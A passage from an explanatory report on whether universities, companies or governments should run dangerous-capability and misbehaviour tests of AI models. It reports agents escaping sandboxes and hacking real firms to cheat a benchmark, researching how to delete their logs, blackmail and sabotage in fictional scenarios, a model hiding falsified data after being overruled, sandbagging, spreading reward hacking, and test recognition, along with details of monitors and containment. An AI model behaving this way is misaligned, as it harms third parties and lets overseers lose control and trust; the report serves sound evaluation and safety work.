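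In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the filter had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in a test of more than 300 artificial prompts and had not flagged any harmless ones. Outsiders can calculate that even if 300 of the prompts had been harmless, zero false alarms would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 1% (1 − 0.05^(1/300)), or up to 10,000 false alarms in a million ordinary conversations. But they can't check whether the harmful prompts resemble what a real weapons programme would ask, or whether the missed 5.2% were the most dangerous ones.

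The agency and Anthropic do not seem to have published what the tests showed about Claude's own knowledge of weapons, so the public knows almost nothing about that capability, though it knows something about the safeguard. Another government with nuclear weapons could provide an independent check, but a university could not.

### What has to stay secret

Test questions about dangerous weapons can be information hazards because they show which problems an attacker has to solve. The correct answers are more hazardous, and transcripts can contain both, along with prompts that got past a model's refusals. Testers have good reason to withhold all of this. They can usually publish the test design, the number of questions or participants, the model version, their level of access to it, the scores and the error margins without helping an attacker.

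Developers often withhold harmless details as well. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, where the alarm threshold for a planning trial was five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold seemed to be 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish its range. Readers can't interpret the result without the range, which nobody could use to build a weapon.

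*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares company reports with STREAM, the reporting standard for such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. The same company could disclose much more about one test than another. Some of the missing details may have been hazardous, but such large differences suggest that habit and choice also affect what companies disclose.

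Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. SecureBio and RAND could correct the explanation of why novices failed in Active Site's trial only because they could read the chats and notebooks. If Active Site had kept these records to itself, readers would still think that 56 people had chosen the right materials, and might overestimate lack of practice as a barrier. The records were easier to share because Active Site's tasks were harmless stand-ins. With more dangerous tasks, the public could not check the records, so a second group with permission to see them would be even more valuable.

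Graded access is a compromise between full publication and full secrecy. SecureBio gives the BioTIER prompts to AI developers and biosecurity researchers whose identity it has verified. Righetti and colleagues support a similar proposal for biological data, which would limit the most concerning new data sets to accredited people with an approved use. In both cases, university researchers who pass the checks could still do the work.

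But whoever controls access to a test may also have an interest in its results. A researcher who suspects BioTIER is flawed has to ask SecureBio for the prompts. A government institute or a second nonprofit could hold a copy and handle requests from critics, so the owner could not turn them away. More copies increase the risk of a leak, but a test provides weaker evidence if only its owner can examine it.

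Withholding information also works only if it isn't available elsewhere. The team that first undid the filtering of the biological model kept its data set private, but Lukosiute's coding agent built a similar one from public sources. Restrictions are therefore most useful for new, unpublished data. Controls on data that is already public may burden honest researchers without stopping anyone else.

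Even scores can help an attacker, since a table of refusal rates shows which models to try. For BioTIER, this risk seems small, because an attacker can find a permissive model without the table by trying a few. Hospitals, regulators and developers benefit more, since they can't easily compare 52 models without it. Publishing would be harder to justify if a test showed that one open model correctly answered dangerous questions that other models could not. Nobody could withdraw the model, so the testers should first tell the developer and the government, and delay publishing the model's name while others prepare. Righetti and colleagues did something similar with a much less dangerous result, sending a draft to AI companies and to American, British and European officials. They offered to delay publication, for example by up to 90 days, if the recipients needed time to respond.

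## Cyberattacks and the danger of running the tests

Hacking is easier than biology to test outside a government laboratory, because many software flaws are public and a computer can check whether an attack worked. AI companies also rely on tests that universities wrote. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from Stanford University, and had added CyberGym and ExploitBench by the time it tested Mythos 5.

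More test-writers would be useful because models keep passing the hard tests. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range AISI had built.

Cyberattack tests used to seem harmless because the targets were fictional. In 2026, agents broke out of one company's tests, got out of others through open internet connections, and attacked real companies and people.

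### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some sandboxes had no internet access but could reach an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the service, and one of them reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know how serious it was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted the cyber tests.

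An unreleased research model was soon working on ExploitGym, the university benchmark with 898 tasks. Its agents set up a new message board, got back online, and on 11 July broke into Hugging Face through flaws the company did not know about. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. By the time OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the agents were also attacking OpenAI's research network. OpenAI connected the two attacks the next day.

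Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of the company's computing credits for free. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. Both explanations mean that the agents hacked a real company to cheat on a test.

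The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). Test designers need to include tasks that a model fails, because otherwise the test can't show the upper limit of the model's ability, but agents that keep failing seem the most likely to look for a way around the rules.

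OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. When staff later ran the current version on the records, they found it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Open connections at Irregular and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six used Irregular's test environments. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

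In four of the runs, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real one. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's staff usually check such names but missed this little-known site. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models attacked a real site in the same way. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to put several models through thousands of simulations, which can't leave much time for checking the set-up.

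Irregular thinks most frontier models could easily have carried out the break-in, because the site lacked common protections. Testers therefore can't assume that an average model is safe to run with an open internet connection.

Of the three models involved, only Anthropic's newest stopped when it recognised that a target was real. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases. In later simulations, in September, the AI Security Institute found the opposite pattern in OpenAI's models, with GPT-6 Astra carrying out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier models did.

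AISI had its own incident from 25 to 28 July and disclosed it in August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs by seven models. They had switched off the developers' filters and deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

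Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The nine runs aren't independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left online. Even so, one run in 12 went wrong at AISI, compared with one in 23,500 at Anthropic. The set-up probably explains most of the difference. AISI's agents had internet access from the start, and a mistake in some prompts made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs without the mistake. A university that did 200 runs would expect about 16 to go wrong at AISI's rate, but would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any go wrong at Anthropic's.

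Similar problems continued after these organisations published their lessons. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three incidents in October in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents did not get any private data.

| Tester | Dates | How agents got online | What alerted the tester | Delay |
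|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July | They broke out of the sandbox | An automatic alarm | 8 days after the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | From April | Someone left the connection open by mistake | Anthropic's search of old records | Up to about three months |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI gave them access | An automatic alarm | Up to three days |

OpenAI, Irregular and AISI are centralized testers with security specialists, so centralizing a test does not make it safe. Universities are not necessarily safer. They rarely get the strongest models with the filters off, so they have had fewer chances to cause this kind of accident, and they might not notice one. Anthropic found its cases only because it had kept its records and went back through them.

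### AISI's nine-week pause

AISI's alarm went off on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models and reviewed the records of all 122 runs. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August and published its report the next day. It also worked with GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

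AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes before restarting them. The first was tighter control of internet access. AISI's other tests already had detailed network controls, but its cyber ranges had allowed open access by default. Staff now have to justify open access when they want to use it.

The second change AISI wanted was live monitoring of each test that could block out-of-bounds actions. In July, general security software had raised the alarm only after the agents had acted.

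AISI also changed how it designs tests. Designers are expected to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance the damage it could do. They also check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most, but not all, of its testing that week. It described the work as a first phase. In August it had begun checking its past tests for unnoticed incidents, and it was still working out the scope of an independent review by METR.

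The pause lasted about nine weeks. Even if the White House had not asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their September models from AISI, the institute probably could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on them before launch.

### What a university would need

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed public list of precautions. The company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow them. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the service that runs the model. The tester keeps the access keys outside the sandbox and checks the whole setup before every evaluation.

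An open model makes isolation simpler, because a university can run it on the same disconnected network as the targets. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that was connected to both the sandbox and the internet, and a fully disconnected network has no such service. Shared university computing clusters often have one because their users need to install software, so the tests need separate machines. A lab that rents a cloud server can't unplug it and has to trust the provider's network settings.

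Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Software can help with this. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* in 2025 and introduced a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can escape. But a good sandbox isn't enough. In July, AISI's agents never broke out of theirs, but they didn't need to because AISI had already given them an internet connection.

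Every prompt should tell the model which systems it may attack and which it must not access. Anthropic recommends phrasing these limits as instructions ("do not use the internet") rather than descriptions ("you have no internet access"). If a description is false, the model has a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But if a model would otherwise attack infrastructure in one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction still leaves one run in a thousand, and testers often do thousands of runs. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) therefore cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. AISI (2026) applies a similar standard to itself, writing in October that a test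 environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because ordinary security software flags the attacks the agent is permitted to make along with the forbidden ones. Irregular had incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In 100,000 runs with ten bad ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. A university doing 200 runs would get about two false alarms, which one person could easily check. But if the monitor automatically ends every run it flags, the tester has to repeat the runs ended by mistake, or the model's score will be too low.

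METR found that agents at OpenAI had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, so a lab should also store its logs on a machine that the agents can't reach.

Someone must also have the authority to stop a run. After a severe alarm, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time people, which few university teams can spare. A smaller team could have software stop runs automatically, or test only while someone is at work. Testing only during working hours would stretch the Japanese institute's 74-hour ExploitBench run to nearly two working weeks. The Australian guidance also recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and giving agents only short-lived passwords that staff can quickly cancel.

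### What to do with newly found flaws

An agent may find a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. OpenAI's agents first used such a flaw in the internal package service on 26 June, and OpenAI had told JFrog, the software's maker, by 8 July. Other users of the software remained exposed in the meantime.

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker, agree on a deadline (often 90 days), and publish the details after a fix is out. A university would need someone responsible for this process, secure storage for any working attack, and rules about who may read the test logs. Publishing logs makes a result easier to check, but a log may contain a complete attack on software that people still use. Testing a closed model also sends the attack through the developer's servers, which a lab can avoid by running an open model on its own machines.

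Even a test that uses old flaws can reveal new ones. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved 69 flags without using the intended flaw. It may have used other old flaws for many of these, but someone has to check whether those exploits still work on current software before releasing the transcripts.

A lab that finds flaws faster than it can report them will build up a stockpile that others may want to steal. Z.ai's partners found 2,436 flaws while testing GLM-5.3. If each flaw took two hours to write up and report, the whole set would take about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of work for one person.

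The plan should also cover notifying victims. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third organisation.

### Which laboratories could manage it

There seems to be no survey of how many universities could meet these requirements, so any estimate is rough. Most computer-security departments could probably test a small open model against known flaws on a disconnected server, since many already keep isolated machines for studying computer viruses. Perhaps a few dozen security groups worldwide could set aside a server big enough for GLM-5.2.

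Testing long attacks requires live monitoring and probably professional staff. Carnegie Mellon is a good candidate for this work because its CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws for decades. Very few university laboratories could safely test unreleased models with the filters off. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory might be able to, because they already do classified work for the US government, but they are more like government contractors than ordinary university departments.

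| Test | Main danger | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws, open model | An overlooked connection to a real network | A disconnected university server |
| Known flaws, closed model with its normal safeguards | The same | A university sandbox that connects only to the developer's service |
| Long attack on a simulated network, open model | The agent goes out of bounds late in the run | A university with separate machines and live monitoring |
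| Long attack, strongest models with filters off | The agent breaks out of the sandbox | Secure premises |
| Search for unpatched flaws in widely used software | Theft or early release of a working attack | Secure premises, or a laboratory experienced in reporting flaws |

Secure premises in this sense have a hardened sandbox, separate networks, staff on call and strict control over who sees the results. The US framework for early access to new models also includes cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, according to Stanciuc.

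Nobody enforces such precautions on a university that downloads an open model. Anthropic's rules apply only to its partners. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop shared standards but does not seek to impose requirements on developers. An expert Scientific American interviewed thinks clearer civil liability might help with failures in testing. If universities had to pay for damage their agents caused, they would have a strong reason to check their networks, though some might decide not to run the tests.

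### Do precautions only slow down defenders?

Attackers can already download GLM-5.3 and use it without any precautions, so restrictions on testers may seem to hinder only people who are trying to help. Defenders sometimes need an open model urgently, as Hugging Face did when it analysed a security breach.

This is a good argument against limiting who may test open models on known flaws, because criminals would ignore the limit and defenders would learn less about what criminals can do. But it doesn't justify testing without containment. A university can still test the same model on a disconnected network, after some extra preparation. If its agent accidentally attacked a hospital, that would add to the harm criminals already cause.

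Containment makes tests less realistic because real attackers use the internet, and Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some scenarios. Testers can copy tools and manuals onto the closed network beforehand, but a model may still do worse if it would have looked up something they didn't include. A score from an offline test is therefore better treated as a lower bound on the model's capability.

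The objection fails for the strongest closed models, because attackers generally can't get them with the filters off. The versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI tested in July were not commercially available. The objection also fails for an unpatched flaw that only the tester has found, because keeping it secret until the software's maker fixes it protects users.

But closed models may not stay ahead for long. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If open models are still four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as AISI estimated, they would catch up to those agents between November 2026 and February 2027. University labs would then need much stronger sandboxes and live monitoring even to test models that anyone can download.

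## Deception, loss of control and persuasion

Weapons and hacking tests measure what a model can do, while deception tests measure what it tends to do when lying or cheating would help it. Loss-of-control tests check whether it would resist shutdown, sabotage its developer's work or copy itself onto other machines. Persuasion tests measure how talking to a model changes what people think or do.

It is harder to establish what a model tends to do than what it can do. One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but testers who catch a model in one lie still have to find out how often it lies and under what conditions. Testing tendencies usually requires less access than testing abilities, though, because testers want to know how the released model behaves with its safety training in place, and an ordinary customer account gives them that version.

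The material is also seldom hazardous. A made-up email about an executive's affair wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so most groups can publish their scenarios and transcripts in full. However, later models may train on the published scenarios and learn to behave well only in those.

### Persuasion experiments with 76,977 people

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its study of AI persuasion in *Science*. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), describes three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then gave their ratings again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

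Ratings moved an average of 11.8 points further with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o than in the control group, compared with 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3. These are average shifts on a scale, not percentages of people who changed sides. In a follow-up one month after the first experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which would reduce a ten-point shift to about four points.

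Models persuaded best when they were told to use plenty of facts and evidence. That instruction produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. However, fact-checks rated only 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The errors may not have made the model more persuasive, since telling a model to invent information did not significantly increase its persuasiveness.

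The persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations. A propagandist running Llama on a laptop would need a replacement for that second model and a lot of data.

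### Why universities could lead on persuasion

Universities already do much of this work. Hackenburg and colleagues include researchers from Oxford, Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics, where one of the two lead authors was based. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and a review board at AISI approved the research. The team registered its studies in advance and published its code.

The published method does not seem to have required a government. The researchers used the closed models either unmodified or with the reply-picking method added, and trained the reply-picker through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Money is a bigger obstacle. At a guessed £3 each, the 76,977 participants would have cost about £230,000, before salaries and computing.

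One department could run a study large enough to check whether a new model persuades people at all, but ranking similar models or instructions takes a sample like AISI's. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points. That is 63 people for a ten-point difference and about 6,300 for a one-point difference.

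Universities also have experience with the harder question of whether a change of opinion leads to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers asked people after a conversation with an AI whether they wished to sign a petition, counted only those who completed every step, and told everyone afterwards what the study was about. The effects on behaviour were sizable. Apart from the AI persuader, this is ordinary social science, and ethics boards have long reviewed studies that temporarily mislead participants.

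Some groups test persuasion without human participants. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models try to change other models' opinions, as reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. This is quick and cheap, but it is a poor guide to how well models persuade people. Further training reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62%, so the score depends heavily on which model is being persuaded.

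The case for universities leading persuasion testing is strong, but it has two gaps. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, so they do not know whether people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. Only the companies that run the chatbots can see how often that happens. Surveys also take time. The experiments ended in May 2025 and the preprint appeared in July, too late to affect the release of the models they tested. A developer that wanted a persuasion test before release would have to give a university early access.

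### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of scenarios in which an AI agent works with a fictional company's email. In the best-known one, the agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Testers count how often the agent threatens to expose the affair.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, reportedly ran the published test on GLM-5.2 and saw blackmail in up to 57% of runs, while two closed models never resorted to it. The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2, by CAISI, has no section on deception, and The Next Web reported that the developer, Z.ai, had published no safety framework for the model. SaferAI therefore supplied evidence that neither CAISI nor Z.ai had published.

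The words "up to" matter because small changes in the instructions can change the result enormously. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study supported by a small grant from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, ran the blackmail scenario on 22 models and two other scenarios on some of those models. The agent can leak secrets in one, and in the other it can cancel an emergency call and leave the executive to die. Each version ran 100 times. The table shows how often the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro took the harmful action.

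| Harm | No added instruction | Told not to jeopardise human safety | Told that all strategies are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 99% | 64% | – |
| Leaking secrets | 54% | 12% | 100% |
| Letting the executive die | 91% | 10–13% | 90% |

SaferAI's 57% thus describes GLM-5.2 under a particular set of instructions. The contrast with the closed models is more reliable if all three models received the same instructions. It also fits *From 8B to Frontier*, where five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models scored 0–1% whatever the wording. But being closed doesn't explain those low scores, because Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed the executive in 95% of runs and OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 did so in 91%.

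A model's behavior in one scenario is also a weak predictor of its behavior in another. The small open model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

Wording can also mislead the people who interpret the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked secrets in 65% of runs when told that a compliance team would review its actions, in 87% when told that nobody would, and in 54% when told neither. *From 8B to Frontier* concludes that the model held back when it thought someone was watching. But the model didn't leak less when told of a review than when told nothing. The 11-point difference between those two conditions could be chance, but there is no sign that the promise of a review restrained the model. It seems more likely that the promise of privacy encouraged it to leak.

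Centralizing testing would not fix its sensitivity to wording, because any single wording can mislead, including one chosen by a government institute. Several groups that independently write their own versions of a test are more likely to find out how much the results vary.

### Invented situations

A fictional office where the inbox happens to contain evidence of an affair does not closely resemble a real deployment. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri, Anthropic's free tool for simulating conversations and workplaces, to try to build more plausible cases. The team included people from Anthropic and AISI.

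In one case, the model was a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment, arguing that it would damage another model's ability to report on itself, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, reported that the experiment had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs.

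Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these numbers. They had adjusted the scenario while testing it on certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so another model may have shown no misbehavior only because nobody had looked for a version that would elicit it. Twenty runs is also a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval is 34% to 74% for 11 of 20 runs, and 0% to 16% for 0 of 20.

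Because they run the service, developers have records of how customers use their agents, and they could use these to build more realistic scenarios. Universities don't have those records, and a government institute would normally have to ask for them. But outsiders are well equipped to find candidate failures, since Petri is free and Lynch and colleagues published all their transcripts.

### Cheating on ordinary work

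Testers can make their tests less dramatic by giving agents routine jobs and checking whether they cheat. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent cheats by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

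InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models cheated even more often, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

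A score of 4.1% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats almost every time in one scenario out of 25 and hardly ever in the others. A business that wants to use the model would face a very different problem in each case. Cawley (2026) draws a further inference in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This is plausible, but Qwen 2.5 7B's uneven record is a reason to test high-stakes situations directly.

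Gray Swan is an independent company, but it keeps its test items private, so outsiders have to trust its results as much as they would those of a government that kept its test secret.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

One academic can run large experiments on reward hacking with ordinary paid access. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's sample size, main measure and analysis beforehand.

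The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark in which one of the visible checks passes only code that returns a wrong answer. The rules forbid writing code just to pass that check, so an agent that returns the wrong answer to pass it is cheating. An honest agent fails the check or reports the fault.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the team's records also cheated.

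Wording also affected how often agents cheated. Lone agents, who had nobody to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 runs after being told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible checks. Agents in teams who had an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68 runs.

Vaid also placed a cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. On one programming problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating can therefore spread, but whether it does depends on the task, and Vaid tested only programming tasks. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

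Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 runs where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Zero in 84 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/84)), which is not far from Gray Swan's 4.1% for the same model on different tasks. The ranking of companies is less consistent across studies. OpenAI's models lead Gray Swan's table, but every OpenAI model Vaid tried, all older than GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

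AISI's figures come from its cyber tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Opus 4.7. If the runs were independent, that is enough to distinguish GPT-5.4's rate from Opus 4.7's, but not from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's view that a model's cheating depends on its training as well as its raw ability.

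The design of Vaid's study compares well with that of the government's. It isolates causes by changing one thing at a time, which a table of cheating rates can't do. Vaid promises to release the data and code on publication, and others will then be able to check the study.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test and refused to take part in any of the 100 runs. Its perfect score could reflect good judgement, recognition of a famous scenario, or both. The same doubt applies to SaferAI's two closed models. Anthropic has also worked on this behaviour since 2025 and reported substantial progress, so the original scenario is now a weak test of its newer models.

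Keeping test scenarios private helps with this, and non-government testers such as Gray Swan can do it. But a model can still identify a scenario it has never seen as a possible test. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs that Lynch and colleagues recorded, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The model clearly still misbehaved when it had mentioned a possible evaluation, but 20 runs are too few to show whether this made any difference.

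Models may also guess wrong about what a test is for. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Forkast, the model tried to game one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but in about 70% of the samples it completely misjudged what the test measured. Those samples therefore reflected neither its natural behaviour nor a successful attempt to look good.

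Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Better access to a model helps testers somewhat. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from ordinary customers, so they can't count how often a model mentions a test. Privileged testers may be able to, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Testers can go further by examining the model's activations. Vaid did this with the open model Llama 3.1 8B and found that when a teammate's cheating was accepted, the activations represented it partly as permission to cheat. Centralization would therefore help with closed models, but outsiders can already use the same tools on open ones. No existing method reliably shows how a model would behave if it were sure that the situation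 was real.

### Training stages that outsiders can't get

Studying how a bad tendency develops requires more than the released model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether training teaches models to please whatever grades them.

A model that cares about its grade and one that cares about its developer's wishes act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate the two motives, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents in which the grader and the developer disagree. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise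 to a supervisor. The difference in how often the copies broke the promise shows how much the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behavior.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. With the early version, the copy that thought the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. With the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and each rate comes from about 300 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On 14 coding tests, the late versions also sided with the grader more on average, though the strength of the trend varied.

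This work required unreleased versions of o3 from several points in training and permission to train them further. No outsider, including a government institute, could have done it without OpenAI's cooperation. It is the clearest case in the study of model behaviour of a result that depended on centralized access, which the developer provided.

Open models can replace part of it. Højmark and colleagues also tested the open model gpt-oss-120b. The ordinary version's behaviour shifted by 33 points on average towards the grader's perceived preferences, and a version that someone else had trained to cheat shifted by 86 points. A well-equipped university could run the same experiment, training its own cheating version if necessary. The experiment shows how deliberate training in cheating affects a finished model, but the o3 result is more worrying because nobody had deliberately trained o3 to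 please its grader.

A few developers also publish the intermediate stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does this for its OLMo models and publishes their training data too. An outsider could apply the same method to each stage to see whether the gap widens. A widening gap would be good evidence that the problem is general. If the gap didn't widen, the reason might be that OLMo models are much smaller than the leading ones and get far less of this kind of training, so they may not understand their situation well enough to tailor their behavior to a grader.

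GLM-5.2 and its further-trained successor, GLM-5.3, are closer in size to the leading models, and both are public, so outsiders can compare them. But both are finished products, and outsiders can't see what happened between the two versions. A university could also train an open model itself, saving copies along the way, and vary the training to find out what causes the change. OpenAI's o3 training run happened once, so even people with access to every stage of it couldn't do this without paying for another run.

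## Arrangements that combine open and controlled testing

A company or government that wants thousands of testers without giving up control can hold a contest that anyone may enter. The organisers supply the models, set the tasks and judge the results.

### Public competitions

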